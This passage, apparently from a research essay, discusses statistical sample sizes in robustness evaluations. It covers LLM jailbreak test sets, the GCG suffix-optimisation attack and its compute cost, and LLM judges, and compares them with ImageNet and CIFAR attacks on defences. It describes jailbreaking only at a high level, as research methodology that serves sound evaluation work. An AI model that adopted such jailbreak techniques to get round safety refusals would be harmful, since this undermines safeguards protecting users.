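Researchers who attack language models face the same problem with even smaller samples. They usually test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request it should refuse. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the common test sets contain only 100 to 500 requests, and that some papers use subsets of 40, 50, 100 or 159. These papers often describe their selection poorly or not at all, and they rarely report uncertainty. Limited compute is one reason for the small samples. GCG, an attack that optimises a string of text added to the request, takes 256,000 forward passes per request at its default settings.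 A hundred requests therefore need about as many passes as AutoAttack needs for 5,000 ImageNet images, usually through a much larger network. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) still uses a selected part of AdvBench for its main results, with two further sets in an appendix. Another paper that used the same selection had 50 requests, which would give a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. For models that take both images and text, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* used 200 images, but one study can't show how common such small sets are.

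Language-model results also depend on more choices than image results do. *SoK* (2025) treats each result as dependent on the target model, the attack, the defence, the sample of requests and the judge. The judge is usually another language model that decides whether the answer was harmful, whereas an image evaluation only compares two labels. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against one model with several reasonable versions of the code, and the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. That 14-point spread is as large as the 95% margin of error for 50 requests. Publishing the list of requests therefore helps make results comparable, but it is not enough.

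### The dispute over requiring the full set

Beyer and colleagues argue that authors should use the full test set for their main claims. They write that the compute savings are misleading when each paper uses its own subset, because anyone comparing a new method with older ones has to run the older ones again. They accept that small samples can be useful as a proof of concept.

On ImageNet, this argument supports a shared list more than the full set. Suppose a team tests a defence on 1,000 images without publishing which ones, and ten later teams each attack it again on 1,000 images of their own, for a total of 11,000. A single evaluation on RobustBench's 5,000 images would take less than half as much compute, while the full set of 50,000 would take more than four times as much. Language-model test sets have only a few hundred requests, so using all of them is much less demanding than attacking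 every image in the full set.

Requiring tests on the full ImageNet set would also favour rich laboratories, especially for defences that are slow to attack. At the speed of the successful attack in *Keep It Real*, testing one diffusion purifier on the full set would take more than eight years on one graphics card. If reviewers insisted on such tests, few groups could publish work on these defences, and those that did would be tempted to use a weaker attack.

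As with MixedNUTS, testing more images would not make up for the weaker attack, and the error can be even larger. Tramèr and colleagues re-examined a defence that combines several networks (an ensemble). Its designers had reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with ten steps. Larger steps lowered this to 26%, and extending the attack to 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Attacking all 10,000 test images with ten steps takes 100,000 attack steps, the same number as attacking 400 images with 250 steps. The ten-step attack gives 48% with a standard error of 0.5 points, and the 250-step attack gives 10% with a standard error of 1.5 points (arithmetic). The second estimate is far closer to the truth, since further attacks lowered the accuracy to 0%.

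Authors with limited compute could share the trained model and leave the full evaluation to others. Carlini and colleagues consider sharing especially important for models that other groups lack the resources to train. Sharing also saves work. In one re-evaluation they describe, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them. RobustBench's own team evaluates shared models independently of the authors. It also accepts results without a shared model, but marks them as unverified and may remove them later.

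Third-party evaluation works less well for the slow defences that authors most need help testing. Croce and colleagues exclude defences that use randomness, have zero gradients or solve an optimisation problem for each image, because no standard attack is reliable for them. That rules out diffusion purifiers, which are randomised and among the slowest defences to test. Volunteers haven't filled the gap either. An earlier site, RobustML, relied entirely on community evaluations, and Croce and colleagues write that it received too few.

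Beyer and colleagues also propose a compromise in which every test set comes with a small fixed subset for development and quick experiments, and authors use the full set only for their main claims. They see a risk that reviewers will come to accept the subset as sufficient, and want the documentation to state what claims each set can support. For ImageNet, a fixed list of 1,000 images could serve for development and RobustBench's 5,000 for most main results, with larger samples for leads of about one percentage point.

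NeurIPS (2026) leaves room for incomplete evidence in its "Concept & Feasibility" category, which is for ideas too large to validate in a single paper and has a high bar for originality and significance. A new kind of defence tested on a few hundred images might qualify, but a small improvement to adversarial training probably would not. Claims of small improvements also need the most images to support them.
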